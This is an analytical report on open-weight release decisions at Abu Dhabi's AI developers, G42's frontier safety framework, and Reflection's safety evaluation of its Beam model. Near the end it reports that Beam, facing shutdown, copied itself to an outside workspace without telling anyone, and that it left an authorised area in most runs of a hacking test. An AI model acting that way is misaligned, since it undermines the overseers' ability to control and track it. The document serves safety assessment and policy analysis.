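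If IFM withheld a model's weights, it could still publish its findings or let approved researchers study the model on its machines. MBZUAI's past releases don't show whether Xing would accept that compromise, because the university has never given up a lead over its rivals by publishing.

Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, describes openness as both a strategic choice and a philosophical preference for Xing. He told her that it "applies pressure on closed systems" and helps countries outside the United States and China to build with advanced AI. A stronger open model would put more pressure on closed developers, so this argument also favours publishing near the frontier.

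### Prestige and recruitment

TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai* (2024) reports that ATRC, TII's parent body, spent millions of dollars on the Falcon models in 2023. Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, then decided to publish them because he thought they would improve the UAE's credibility and attract talent if they were as good as internal tests showed. He told TIME that two years earlier few people would have associated the UAE with AI.

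Falcon also gave the UAE something to offer other governments. TIME reported that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed deals to use the models. Xing described MBZUAI to Goldman as part of a national effort to build soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force.

It is hard to predict what a government that cared mainly about prestige would do with a dangerous model. Publishing the world's most capable model would bring Abu Dhabi more attention than any of its releases so far. But if criminals used it to shut down hospitals, people would associate the country with the attack.

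A developer with an established reputation also has less need to publish weights. In 2023 TII was a little-known laboratory with impressive test scores, and outsiders could download Falcon and check those scores themselves. A better-known developer could get most of the credit by inviting independent testers or offering the model through an API.

The same is true of recruitment. Thomas reports in *Man on a Mission* that Abu Dhabi set up ATRC partly to make the city a destination for global talent. IFM now has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Many researchers want to publish, and a university that forbade it would struggle to hire them. But researchers can publish papers without publishing weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic attract leading researchers while keeping their best models closed. A developer at the frontier could attract researchers with its model and its computing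 power.

If IFM closed a model, it might still lose people who joined because it publishes everything, and they would be the people who know how to build its next model.

### Winning users

A newcomer has to give people a reason to switch from a product they already use. When TII published Falcon-40B, The National (2023) wrote that openness would set it apart from Google and OpenAI. Both companies had kept their main models closed, saying that people might use them to spread misinformation or other dangerous content. Al Bannai instead said TII was "disrupting LLM access" for researchers and entrepreneurs.

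In 2024 ATRC announced the Falcon Foundation, with $300 million for open-source AI. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* said this appeared to be an attempt to create a global standard, as the Linux Foundation had done with Linux, a free operating system. According to CXO Insight ME, the foundation would help adapt Falcon to particular industries. Companies that build products on a model have a reason to stay with its developer for the next version.

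Inception had a similar aim for Jais, on a smaller scale. MBZUAI said in 2023 that publishing the model would draw in developers and help an Arabic-language AI industry grow.

Companies often stop giving a product away once people will pay for it, but Abu Dhabi's developers are under less pressure to do so because the state covers much of the cost. GFCC, an international network of competitiveness councils, argues that open models can't sustain themselves without large outside funding, and notes that the UAE government financed Falcon. ATRC also helped found AI71, a start-up that sells services built on Falcon. The government has enough oil wealth that it could afford to give away even the world's best model if it wanted to.

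Al Bannai does not intend to release everything, however. He told TIME that the UAE could train future proprietary models for government and business clients on private data, such as the records of hospitals and state-backed industries. He called that data "the real jewel". TII therefore already accepts that some models are worth more if it keeps them proprietary, even when no one thinks they are dangerous.

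Hakim Hacid of TII told Analytics India Magazine that the institute was exploring how small its models could be, because it wanted them to run on ordinary devices. A phone can run a model offline only if it has the weights, so the developer has to distribute them in some form. A frontier model, by contrast, would probably need a data centre, and most customers would have to use it through someone's API even if the weights were public.

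### Independence from foreign suppliers

At the launch of Falcon-Emirati in October 2026, Al Bannai said owning such technology gives the UAE real freedom to keep developing it and set its own priorities. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) also quotes TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, on the need for sovereign AI that understands the language people use every day.

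Control is a good reason to build a model in the UAE, but not a good reason to publish its weights. The UAE would have the same control over Falcon-Emirati if TII had kept the weights private.

At the launch of K2 Think V2, MBZUAI said that making every stage open and reproducible ensured both scientific credibility and "national AI sovereignty". It is right about credibility, because outsiders can check the work. But IFM's independence comes from building the model itself, and it would have been just as independent if it had kept the model private.

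Publishing makes other countries more independent. Al Bannai told TIME that countries should have an open alternative to the largest companies' proprietary AI. A ministry in Serbia that holds Falcon's weights can keep using them even if TII closes. But the UAE could give a trusted government a copy under contract instead of publishing the weights, although each additional copy would make a leak more likely.

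The Abu Dhabi government's plans for using AI don't depend on publishing weights. The Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027 aims to make the emirate's government the world's first "AI-native" one by 2027, but a government can run its services just as easily on a model whose weights are private.

### Reassuring Washington

The United States has worried that advanced chips or research in the UAE could benefit China. In *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), MBZUAI asked Xing what access the university had to chips that the United States bans from export to China. He replied that MBZUAI had bought its chips legally and controlled access to its facilities, and said, "Our projects are open-source."

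Publishing everything would be a sensible way for MBZUAI to answer suspicion about secret research, because a Chinese visitor would have little to steal and American officials could inspect what the university has built. Xing told Goldman that the UAE was a "strong island" of alignment with the United States in the Middle East, and that MBZUAI spread American research norms there. He also warned that other countries would set the direction of AI if the United States did not support institutions like his.

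In July 2025, publishing weights matched American policy. Goldman reported that a draft White House plan promoted open-source and open-weight AI. G42 has also worked on its relationship with the US government. AAP's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, discussed cooperation with the White House AI adviser David Sacks in Davos in January 2026.

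If Abu Dhabi publishes weights mainly to please Washington, it would probably keep a dangerous model's weights private for the same reason. Publishing them would give them to China along with everyone else, which the American chip restrictions are meant to prevent. Abu Dhabi would therefore ask Washington before releasing such a model.

### No stated limit

The leaders of TII, ATRC, G42 and MBZUAI do not appear to have publicly named a capability level at which they would stop publishing weights, except in G42's written safety framework. Al Bannai explained to TIME why he released Falcon but didn't describe a model he would refuse to release. Xing's statement at the K2 Horizon launch includes no exception for dangerous capabilities.

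GCC AI Research's *The RenAIssance* summarises an essay in which Xing rejects exaggerated claims that AI threatens human existence and contrasts them with dangers he considers real, such as climate change and nuclear war. He also warns that too much regulation could stifle start-ups and open-source developers. Based on this summary, he would probably oppose a broad legal limit on open models. But he could doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and still refuse to publish a model that could disable a power grid.

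These leaders haven't promised to publish every model either, so they could withhold one without breaking their word. Outsiders can't predict when they would.

### Who controls TII

TII belongs to ATRC, which the Ruler of Abu Dhabi created by law in May 2020. The law, published in *The Official Gazette* (Abu Dhabi Government, 2020), sets out a short chain of command.

The Executive Council, Abu Dhabi's cabinet, oversees ATRC. The council's chairman appoints ATRC's board, which has at least five members serving renewable three-year terms. He also appoints the secretary general, who runs ATRC day to day. ATRC must report to the council every three months, or whenever the council asks. The council can add to ATRC's functions, remove them or give them to another body.

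The law also puts ATRC in charge of carrying out strategies for the intellectual property its research produces, which plausibly includes a model's weights. TIME's account suggests that, in practice, Al Bannai himself decided to release Falcon. If he decided to keep a new Falcon model private, TII would almost certainly have to comply.

ATRC's *Executive Board* page, as it stood in April 2024, lists Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, as chairman of both the Executive Council and ATRC's board. As chairman of the Council, he appointed himself chairman of the board in a resolution announced in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution to restructure Advanced Technology Research*. The Executive Council is therefore not a fully independent check on ATRC.

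### Who controls G42 and MBZUAI

Abu Dhabi's government founded G42, according to The Express Tribune, but G42 is a company, so the law on ATRC doesn't govern its decisions. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, oversees G42, and Peng Xiao runs it. Microsoft's Brad Smith sits on the board and could ask about a dangerous model and object to its release, but he couldn't outvote the other directors.

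MBZUAI is formally more independent of the government. The UAE government founded it by decree in 2019 and funds it, but Xing said in the 2024 interview that it had operated with "full autonomy" since he became president. He described its trustees as part-time people from universities and industry who help keep the university to its mission. If this is accurate, Xing and IFM's managers probably decide on ordinary releases themselves.

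The government might still be able to intervene despite the university's autonomy in research. Sultan Al Jaber, who chaired the trustees in 2024, is a UAE government minister and also runs Abu Dhabi's national oil company. His successor, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is the chief executive of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund. A university president who depends on state money would find it very hard to publish a model if the chairman asked him not to.

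### The council above all three

The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council connects the three developers. The Ruler created it in January 2024 to develop and carry out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. The law firm Akin says in *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) that the council has also taken on an important role in regulating AI.

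Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI and Advanced Technology Council Reconstituted as Abu Dhabi Pushes Toward ‘AI-Native’* also identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. The council has eleven members, and Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) lists the other posts many of them hold. The table shows the people with the closest links to the developers.

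| Person | Position on the AI council | Link to a developer | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | chairman | oversees G42 | national security adviser, deputy ruler |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | vice-chairman | chairs ATRC's board | crown prince, chairman of the Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | secretary general | chairs MBZUAI's trustees; on ATRC's board in April 2024 | head of Mubadala, vice-chair of MGX |
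| Faisal Al Bannai | member | secretary general of ATRC | chairman of the defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | member | chief executive of G42 | board member of MGX |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | member | trustee of MBZUAI | head of the finance department, board member of MGX |
| Sultan Al Jaber | member | on ATRC's board in April 2024; former chairman of MBZUAI's trustees | minister of industry |

MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investment company. Two more members of the AI council, Mohamed Al Suwaidi and Ahmed Al Kuttab, were on ATRC's board in April 2024. Six of that board's seven members now sit on the council. The seventh, Mansoor Al Mansoori, was G42's chief operating officer at the time, so a senior G42 manager was helping to oversee TII.

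The council's announced remit covers policy and does not mention approving individual models. But the council hardly needs written authority to block one. If Sheikh Tahnoon asked its members to keep a model private, they could give that instruction at all three developers.

Xing, the strongest advocate of open science among Abu Dhabi's AI leaders, isn't a member himself, so he would have to rely on MBZUAI's trustees to represent his view.

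### Whether the law requires a review

The ATRC law doesn't require anyone to review a model before publication. It has no rules on safety tests or on who must approve a release. The only outside reviewer it mentions is a certified auditor, who examines ATRC's accounts.

The UAE's separate export-control law might require developers to get a permit before publishing weights. That depends on whether the law covers model weights and whether it treats posting a file for anyone to download as an export. The three developers have openly published many models since 2023, which suggests that any permit requirement hasn't stopped ordinary releases, but a much more dangerous model could fall into a different category.

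The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that decisions to release open weights rest solely on developers' judgement, without shared standards. This is only partly true of Abu Dhabi, where the government backs the developers and can influence their judgement from inside. Its leaders could stop a release with a phone call, whereas a government that wants to stop a private company from publishing may need a new law and may have to defend it in court.

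### Fast decisions that outsiders can't check

Suppose IFM finds, the evening before a release, that its new model can break into well-defended networks. Xing could postpone the release himself. If he refused, a worried colleague could contact Al Mubarak, who chairs the trustees and could take the matter straight to the AI council. At TII the route would be shorter, because Al Bannai runs ATRC and is also on the council.

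The government can also change formal rules quickly. The 2020 law took effect when the Ruler signed it on 20 May, eleven days before it appeared in the Official Gazette. It also repealed a 2019 law that had set up an earlier research authority. If Abu Dhabi's leaders wanted to ban the publication of a certain kind of model by law, they could probably have the ban in force before most people knew about it.

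Stopping a dangerous release depends on someone finding the danger and reporting it in time. Officials would not learn of it from the published tests of Falcon, Jais and K2, because those tests don't measure how much a model could help with a serious attack. A quarterly report to the Executive Council would come too late if TII had published the model two months earlier.

The people who could stop a release also have reasons to want one. Several of them have spent years building the UAE's reputation in AI, and they may hear about a record-breaking model long before they hear about its risks. If they wanted the model published in time for an international summit, a researcher who asked for another month of tests would have no independent regulator to turn to.

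Military interests could push against publishing weights. Al Bannai chairs a defence group, and the chairman of the AI council is the national security adviser. A model that can find unknown flaws in foreign computer systems is far more valuable to a government if its rivals don't have it, so Abu Dhabi might keep the weights private and use the model itself. That would keep the model away from ordinary criminals, but other countries would reasonably worry about how the UAE was using it.

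Outsiders couldn't do much about any of these decisions. ATRC reports to the Executive Council, and the ATRC law gives nobody else a right to see its reports. A foreign government could protest or withhold something that Abu Dhabi wants, but it couldn't use that law to demand test results or force TII to delay. If Abu Dhabi announced that it had held back a model for safety reasons, other countries would have to trust the announcement.

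Abu Dhabi could fix part of this problem without a new law. As secretary general of ATRC, Al Bannai can already propose policies to its board, so he could propose that TII test every model for dangerous capabilities and get the board's approval before publishing it. MBZUAI's trustees could ask the same of IFM. If both bodies published these rules and named an outside tester, people elsewhere could at least check whether the developers had followed them.

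## What the developers have promised about dangerous capabilities

G42 has published rules on dangerous capabilities, and TII promised in 2024 to do the same. MBZUAI, which makes the K2 models, doesn't appear to have published or promised any.

### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 organisations, including G42 and TII, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about severe risks. In its press release, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the UAE had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

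MBZUAI is not among the 16 original signatories. The list grew in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four companies were added, so MBZUAI, a university, is probably not one of the additions.

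The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each signatory promises to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- explain in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
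- publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025

If safeguards can't keep the risks below the thresholds, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The text has no rule about open weights. It mentions weights only in calling for good security for unreleased ones. But signatories also have to consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, which matters a great deal for a downloadable model. Suppose TII set a threshold at the ability to break into a hospital's network without human help, and a new Falcon model reached it. If TII offered the model only through an API, it could screen requests and ban attackers, which might reduce the risk enough. If it published the weights, it would have to assume that attackers would retrain the model to remove its refusals, so an honest assessment would rule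 out publication.

TII would choose that threshold itself, though. The commitments call for advice from "trusted actors", including the home government where appropriate. But TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so advice from the UAE's government would hardly be outside advice. The text also sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

The definition of frontier AI leaves a bigger gap, because the promises apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". None of Abu Dhabi's releases has come close. Read literally, the definition would also exclude many dangerous models in the future. If TII matched GPT-6 Astra in the middle of 2027, OpenAI might by then have a much better model, and TII could claim that its promises didn't cover its own. A developer that always stayed a few months behind could publish everything it built without breaking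 its promises, even though the existence of better models elsewhere wouldn't make its models any less useful to attackers.

### The capabilities G42's framework covers

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). G42 says it built the framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

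The framework covers two kinds of dangerous capability, biological and cyber, and METR quotes the threshold for each. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it can automatically carry out "powerful" attacks that could do "critical" damage, whether or not the target is secured. G42 names autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

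G42's cyber threshold looks lower than OpenAI's High level. To reach High, a model must automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. G42 also counts attacks on unsecured targets, which are much easier. A model that could only break into badly maintained water systems might therefore cross G42's threshold if the damage was serious enough.

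G42 doesn't put a number on "powerful" or "critical", so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold. Magic, an American company that makes coding models, is more precise. One of its cyber thresholds is a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. That is still difficult to measure, but testers would know what to look for.

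### How G42 would test a model

G42 first tests its model on public and in-house benchmarks related to the dangerous capability. If the model scores lower on the public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If these preliminary tests can't rule out the capability, G42 runs more detailed tests.

This saves a lot of work on weak models. Jais 2 70B, for example, scored slightly lower on average than Llama 3.1 70B on English tests. If it also scored lower on hacking tests, and Llama was known to be safely below the threshold, G42 would have little reason to spend months on further tests.

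The shortcut works less well for a model like K2 Horizon. GLM-5.2 beats it at command-line work, but it would be hard to call GLM-5.2 definitely below G42's threshold, because on AISI's separate hacking tasks it roughly matched a model that OpenAI had treated as High. Applying G42's rules to K2 Horizon would therefore require a different comparison model or the detailed tests.

The framework is also better than the published safety tests of Jais and K2 in one important respect, because G42 promises to use fine-tuning, careful prompting and tools to get past refusals and find out what a model can do. G42 also says it may test models made for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language.

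### What each safeguard level requires

G42 has two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. The deployment scale covers measures to stop people from misusing models that G42 offers them, and the security scale covers measures to stop unauthorized people from obtaining the weights.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no new safeguards for catastrophic dangers | no new safeguards; possible open-source release |
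| 2 | even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | malicious people and groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | the model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | the weights and main technical secrets are safe from thieves with state support |
| 4 | the model resists concerted misuse with state support | the weights are safe from thieves with state support |

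METR quotes nearly identical wording for levels 3 and 4 of the security scale, so it isn't clear what G42 would do differently at the top level.

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold that requires stronger measures, such as those at level 3. This implies that the existing biological and cyber thresholds require level 2. If G42 can't reach the necessary deployment level, "the model's deployment must be restricted". If it can't reach the necessary security level, it must pause development of the model's capabilities.

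The "restricted" standard in G42's framework is weaker than the Seoul promise not to deploy at all. For example, G42 could offer a dangerous model to a few banks to test their own defences and still comply with its framework.

### Whether G42 could publish weights above a threshold

G42 mentions open-source release only once in its summary of the framework, at security level 1, for models with no significant security risks. Level 2 requires G42 to make it almost certain that terrorists and criminals can't obtain the weights, which rules out posting them on Hugging Face.

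The deployment rules lead to the same conclusion. G42's summary lists real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour as level 2 safeguards, and G42 would lose all of them if it published the weights.

Publishing the weights would give criminals the same file that G42's security levels are meant to protect from theft. Someone at G42 could still argue that the levels don't cover a release the company chooses to make, but this argument is weak and ignores the deployment rules. Google DeepMind kept open release as an option by writing an exception into its framework, which allows weaker security if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. METR quotes no similar exception from G42.

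The rules are less clear about fully open releases. Level 2 protects the weights and "sensitive data", but technical secrets are protected only at level 3. G42 could perhaps withhold a level 2 model's weights and still publish most of its training recipe. So it would need to extend the level 2 rules before publishing as much as IFM does.

### Who decides, and who checks

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. Its four members are G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the company's Executive Leadership Committee.

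The same committee approves changes to the framework. If the board objected to a release, G42's senior managers could change the rule the board relied on. They would probably have to publish the change and their reasons, because the Seoul commitments require signatories to do so, but the weights might already be online by then.

Aletihad's report credits G42 with "independent governance mechanisms", but this overstates their independence, since everyone on the board works for G42. The main outside check is an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate and how it compares with industry standards. This is useful, but a reviewer could find the rules excellent without checking whether G42 had followed them for a particular model. G42 also promises annual transparency reports, which would be a good place to publish test results and the reasons for each release.

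### What outside assessments show

G42's framework includes all nine of the common elements that METR looks for, such as capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and rules for updating the policy. The only other companies whose frameworks include all nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR checks only whether an element is present, so a vague threshold counts as much as a precise one.

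Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The standards came from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low across the group. Stelling and colleagues think this may be natural in such a new field, but they also found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish later whether it kept its promise.

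G42's cyber threshold doesn't specify how "powerful" an attack must be to count. If G42 published a model that then helped criminals shut down a port, it could say the attack wasn't powerful enough, and outsiders would have no agreed figure with which to dispute that.

SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, and METR both helped G42 write the framework, so neither is a fully independent judge of G42. Their help may have improved the framework, but G42 still needs an assessment from someone who had no part in writing it.

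### Whether G42 has used the framework

The published results for G42's models give little sign of such testing. Jais 2 came out ten months after the framework, but its published safety tests did not measure uplift. G42 may have run the preliminary tests privately, found that Jais 2 was weaker than some safe model, and stopped there, as its rules would have allowed.

Timing may also be part of the explanation. G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. It would set up the governance board and basic security in the first six months, then expand its safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, over the next six. If G42 started when it published the framework, it released Jais 2 during the second phase. On that schedule the second phase has now ended, so a Jais model released now should have the full set of safeguards.

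It's less certain that the framework covers models G42 releases with others. METR quotes rules for "our models" and "a given G42 model". These terms clearly cover Jais, because G42's subsidiary Inception publishes it. K2 Think V2 is harder to classify because IFM built it but released it with G42 and Cerebras. G42 could reasonably say either that the model belonged to IFM or that G42 was responsible for it because it put its name on the release.

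The better rule would apply G42's framework to every release the company takes part in. Otherwise a partner could publish a model that the framework bars G42 from publishing, and G42 would still get some of the credit.

### TII and MBZUAI

TII promised to publish a framework by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, did not include one from TII as of that December. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR mentioned IBM and Samsung as examples of other companies with similar documents, but not TII. METR may have missed something, and TII may have published a framework since December, but on this evidence TII probably missed the deadline by at least ten months.

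G42 published its framework on time even though it had no frontier models, so having none would be a weak reason for TII not to write one. It's also much easier to agree on a threshold before anyone has spent a year building a model that reaches it, and before a minister is waiting to announce that model.

MBZUAI doesn't appear to have made any promise about dangerous capabilities, and it isn't on METR's list either. Its clearest public commitment, made through LLM360, is to openness, with no exception for dangerous models. The K2 team advises against giving K2 Horizon broad authority as an agent, which is useful to customers but doesn't limit what IFM may publish.

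### If a successor to K2 Horizon crossed the cyber threshold

Suppose IFM trains a larger K2 model in 2027. IFM's testers remove the model's refusals and give it a copy of an electricity company's network to attack. The model breaks in without help and could cut off the power to a city. On any reasonable reading, it would have crossed G42's cyber threshold.

IFM has made no known promise that would stop it from publishing the weights. MBZUAI didn't sign the Seoul commitments, and G42's framework doesn't bind a university. If G42 were a partner in the release, its governance board should object, and G42 could refuse to lend its name, computers or staff. IFM could still publish the model alone if it had the weights and enough computing power to finish the work.

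The answer would be different if one of the other developers had trained the same model.

| Developer | Promise that applies | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM, alone | none known | nothing | – |
| IFM, with G42 | G42's framework, if joint releases count | G42 must not take part in publishing the weights | IFM can publish without G42 |
| G42 (Jais) | G42's framework, and the Seoul commitments if the model is at the frontier | G42 must keep the weights private | G42's managers can change the framework |
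| TII (Falcon) | the Seoul commitments, if the model is at the frontier | TII must not deploy the model if it can't control the risk | TII has no known threshold |

IFM might never learn that its model had crossed the threshold, since it reported no test of this kind for K2 Horizon. A promise not to publish dangerous models would do little good unless IFM also promised to test for dangerous capabilities.

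Competition would make even G42's promise harder to keep. Its cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether other open models can already do it. If a Chinese developer had already published the weights of an equally capable model, G42 would still have to keep its own private. Its managers could then reasonably argue for changing the rule, because one more release might add little risk. That argument wouldn't apply if G42's were the first open model to reach the threshold, which is when keeping the promise would matter most.

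## How other developers decide whether to publish weights

Reflection AI, an American start-up, justified publishing the weights of its first model, Beam, in 2026 by arguing that one more release adds little risk. Meta kept its main new model closed and published a smaller one. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, still publishes its leading models, but it let security testers try the latest one first.

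### How Reflection rated Beam

Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, almost the same active count as K2 Horizon's flagship. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the first stage of training used 23.8 trillion tokens. By the rule used above for K2 Horizon, that stage took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 40% more than the two main training stages of IFM's flagship. The estimate omits later training, including four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia chips.

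Beam is probably a stronger agent than K2 Horizon. It scored 80.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just behind GLM-5.2 at 81.0%, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). K2 Horizon was much further behind GLM-5.2 in IFM's own comparison.

Reflection and IFM both chose the Apache 2.0 license, but they planned their safety reporting differently. Help Net Security reported that when Reflection announced Beam in October, it was still testing the model and intended to publish the safety results with the weights. IFM published its results more than ten weeks after it launched K2 Horizon.

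Reflection rates models under its own Open Safety Framework, which covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer monitor, correct or stop a model. It rated Beam "Limited" in all four areas. This means that, relative to comparable open-weight models, Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially increase threats.

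| Risk | Main tests | Beam's result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | four knowledge tests, two DNA-design tasks, a refusal test, a trial with 20 people | above the expert reference on all four knowledge tests; first to eighth of 13 open models | Limited |
| Chemical weapons | 408 multiple-choice questions | 62.4% correct; other models scored up to 78.2% | Limited |
| Cyberattacks | 50 hacking challenges | better than other Western open models, behind the leading open models | Limited |
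| Loss of control | 16 scenarios, plus tests of how easily people can monitor the model | never resisted shutdown; tried to copy itself in one scenario | Limited |

### What Beam knows about biology

Beam's answers show more knowledge of hazardous laboratory work than the rating might suggest. It got 61% of 100 questions about handling dangerous human pathogens right, the highest score of the 13 models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that the median expert biologist scores below 31% on questions in their own field. The next four models scored within one percentage point of Beam, so Reflection could fairly call Beam's ability typical of the field.

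Beam did worse when it had to carry out tasks. One was to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. The other was to disguise a sequence from the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Beam came eleventh on both, though it rose to fifth on the second when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts. It never refused the second task, but it refused 64.6% of written requests for high-risk biological help, the second-highest rate in the group.

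### The uplift trial

Reflection also ran a small human trial, a kind of test that IFM didn't report for K2 Horizon. Reflection recruited 20 people without a science education and gave half of them an early version of Beam and half Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the assigned model. Nobody did laboratory work. An expert scored the plans against 14 indicators.

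The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. Most of this difference came from one person in the Kimi group who scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero.

Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model offers novices material help. Ten people per group is too few to support that conclusion. If a model helped one novice in twenty to produce a good plan, a group of ten would include no such novice about 60% of the time. The score of 56 is a reason to run a larger trial.

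The trial had no group working with only a search engine and textbooks, so it compares Beam with another model but doesn't measure how much either adds to ordinary tools. Part of the difference between the models may come from refusals, which an attacker could remove with further training. In Reflection's conversation tests, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63.0% for Kimi K3.

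### Chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control

The chemistry rating is based on much less evidence. Besides testing whether Beam would answer harmful requests, Reflection reports one four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge. Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of the range for the models Reflection compared. This supports a claim that Beam adds little, but it doesn't show whether Beam could guide someone through making a chemical weapon.

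Reflection tested Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks with 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular, in which the model has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one and most of the ten that require a long operation with several stages. Reflection used a general agent program and accepts that a better one could raise the scores.

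Reflection tested for loss of control by giving Beam ordinary tasks that included an opportunity to weaken a control on itself. Beam never resisted shutdown or interfered with oversight. But in one scenario, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace without telling anyone. When it did this, it had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that copying itself wasn't allowed.

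Reflection treats this as less worrying because Beam acted to finish the task, not to preserve itself. But the reason would matter little to a company that had lost track of a copy. The scenario was artificial, and Reflection notes that some other models scored better only because they didn't detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

### What the outside evaluators found

Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts, depending on the type of task, but completed none of the full attack scenarios. According to Reflection, Irregular judged that the version of Beam it tested didn't materially change the cyber threat.

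Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario to get harmful help from Beam. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the cyber ones. This is a harder test than IFM's chat tests of K2 Horizon, which used each question only once. Gray Swan also gave Beam a hacking exercise that Beam could finish only by leaving the authorised area, and Reflection reports that Beam did so in four of five attempts.

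These companies add expertise and private tests, but Reflection assigned the levels itself. It also reports no test of a version deliberately trained for harm, although Beam's public weights allow others to train one. Reflection says it excluded malware source code and similar cyber material from the training data, but it plans filters for other specific harms only for future models.

### The marginal-risk argument

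Reflection's case for publishing Beam resembles the K2 team's case for K2-65B, since people could already get a comparable model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 today. If Reflection had kept Beam private, that person would have used one of those instead, and hospitals, researchers and companies would have had one fewer model to choose from. This is a good argument for publishing a model in the middle of the field. It is also easier to check using Reflection's comparisons with up to 12 other open models than using IFM's comparisons on general benchmarks.

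The argument holds only if the older models are equally useful to an attacker in practice, which depends partly on cost. Help Net Security reported Reflection's claim that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing work of GLM-5.2 for similar results on advanced reasoning tests. The figure is a rough estimate and doesn't measure actual spending. But if it is approximately right, an attacker with a fixed budget could make several times as many attempts with Beam, even though it is no better than GLM-5.2 at any single attempt.

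The more serious weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model succeeds in 20% of attacks on a set of realistic company networks. A developer publishes one that succeeds in 23% and calls the difference immaterial. A rival does the same with 26%. After ten steps, the best open model succeeds in 50%, although no developer published a model much stronger than those already available. Reflection does not specify how large a shift would count as "material" and stop this sooner.

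The argument doesn't help a developer whose model is more capable than any open model, unless a closed model has the same ability. Reflection partly rules out this exception in its definition of Critical, the level for a decisive contribution to a severe cyberattack. The definition compares a model with open models already released and with frontier models that lack robust safeguards, so a well-protected closed model wouldn't justify an open release.

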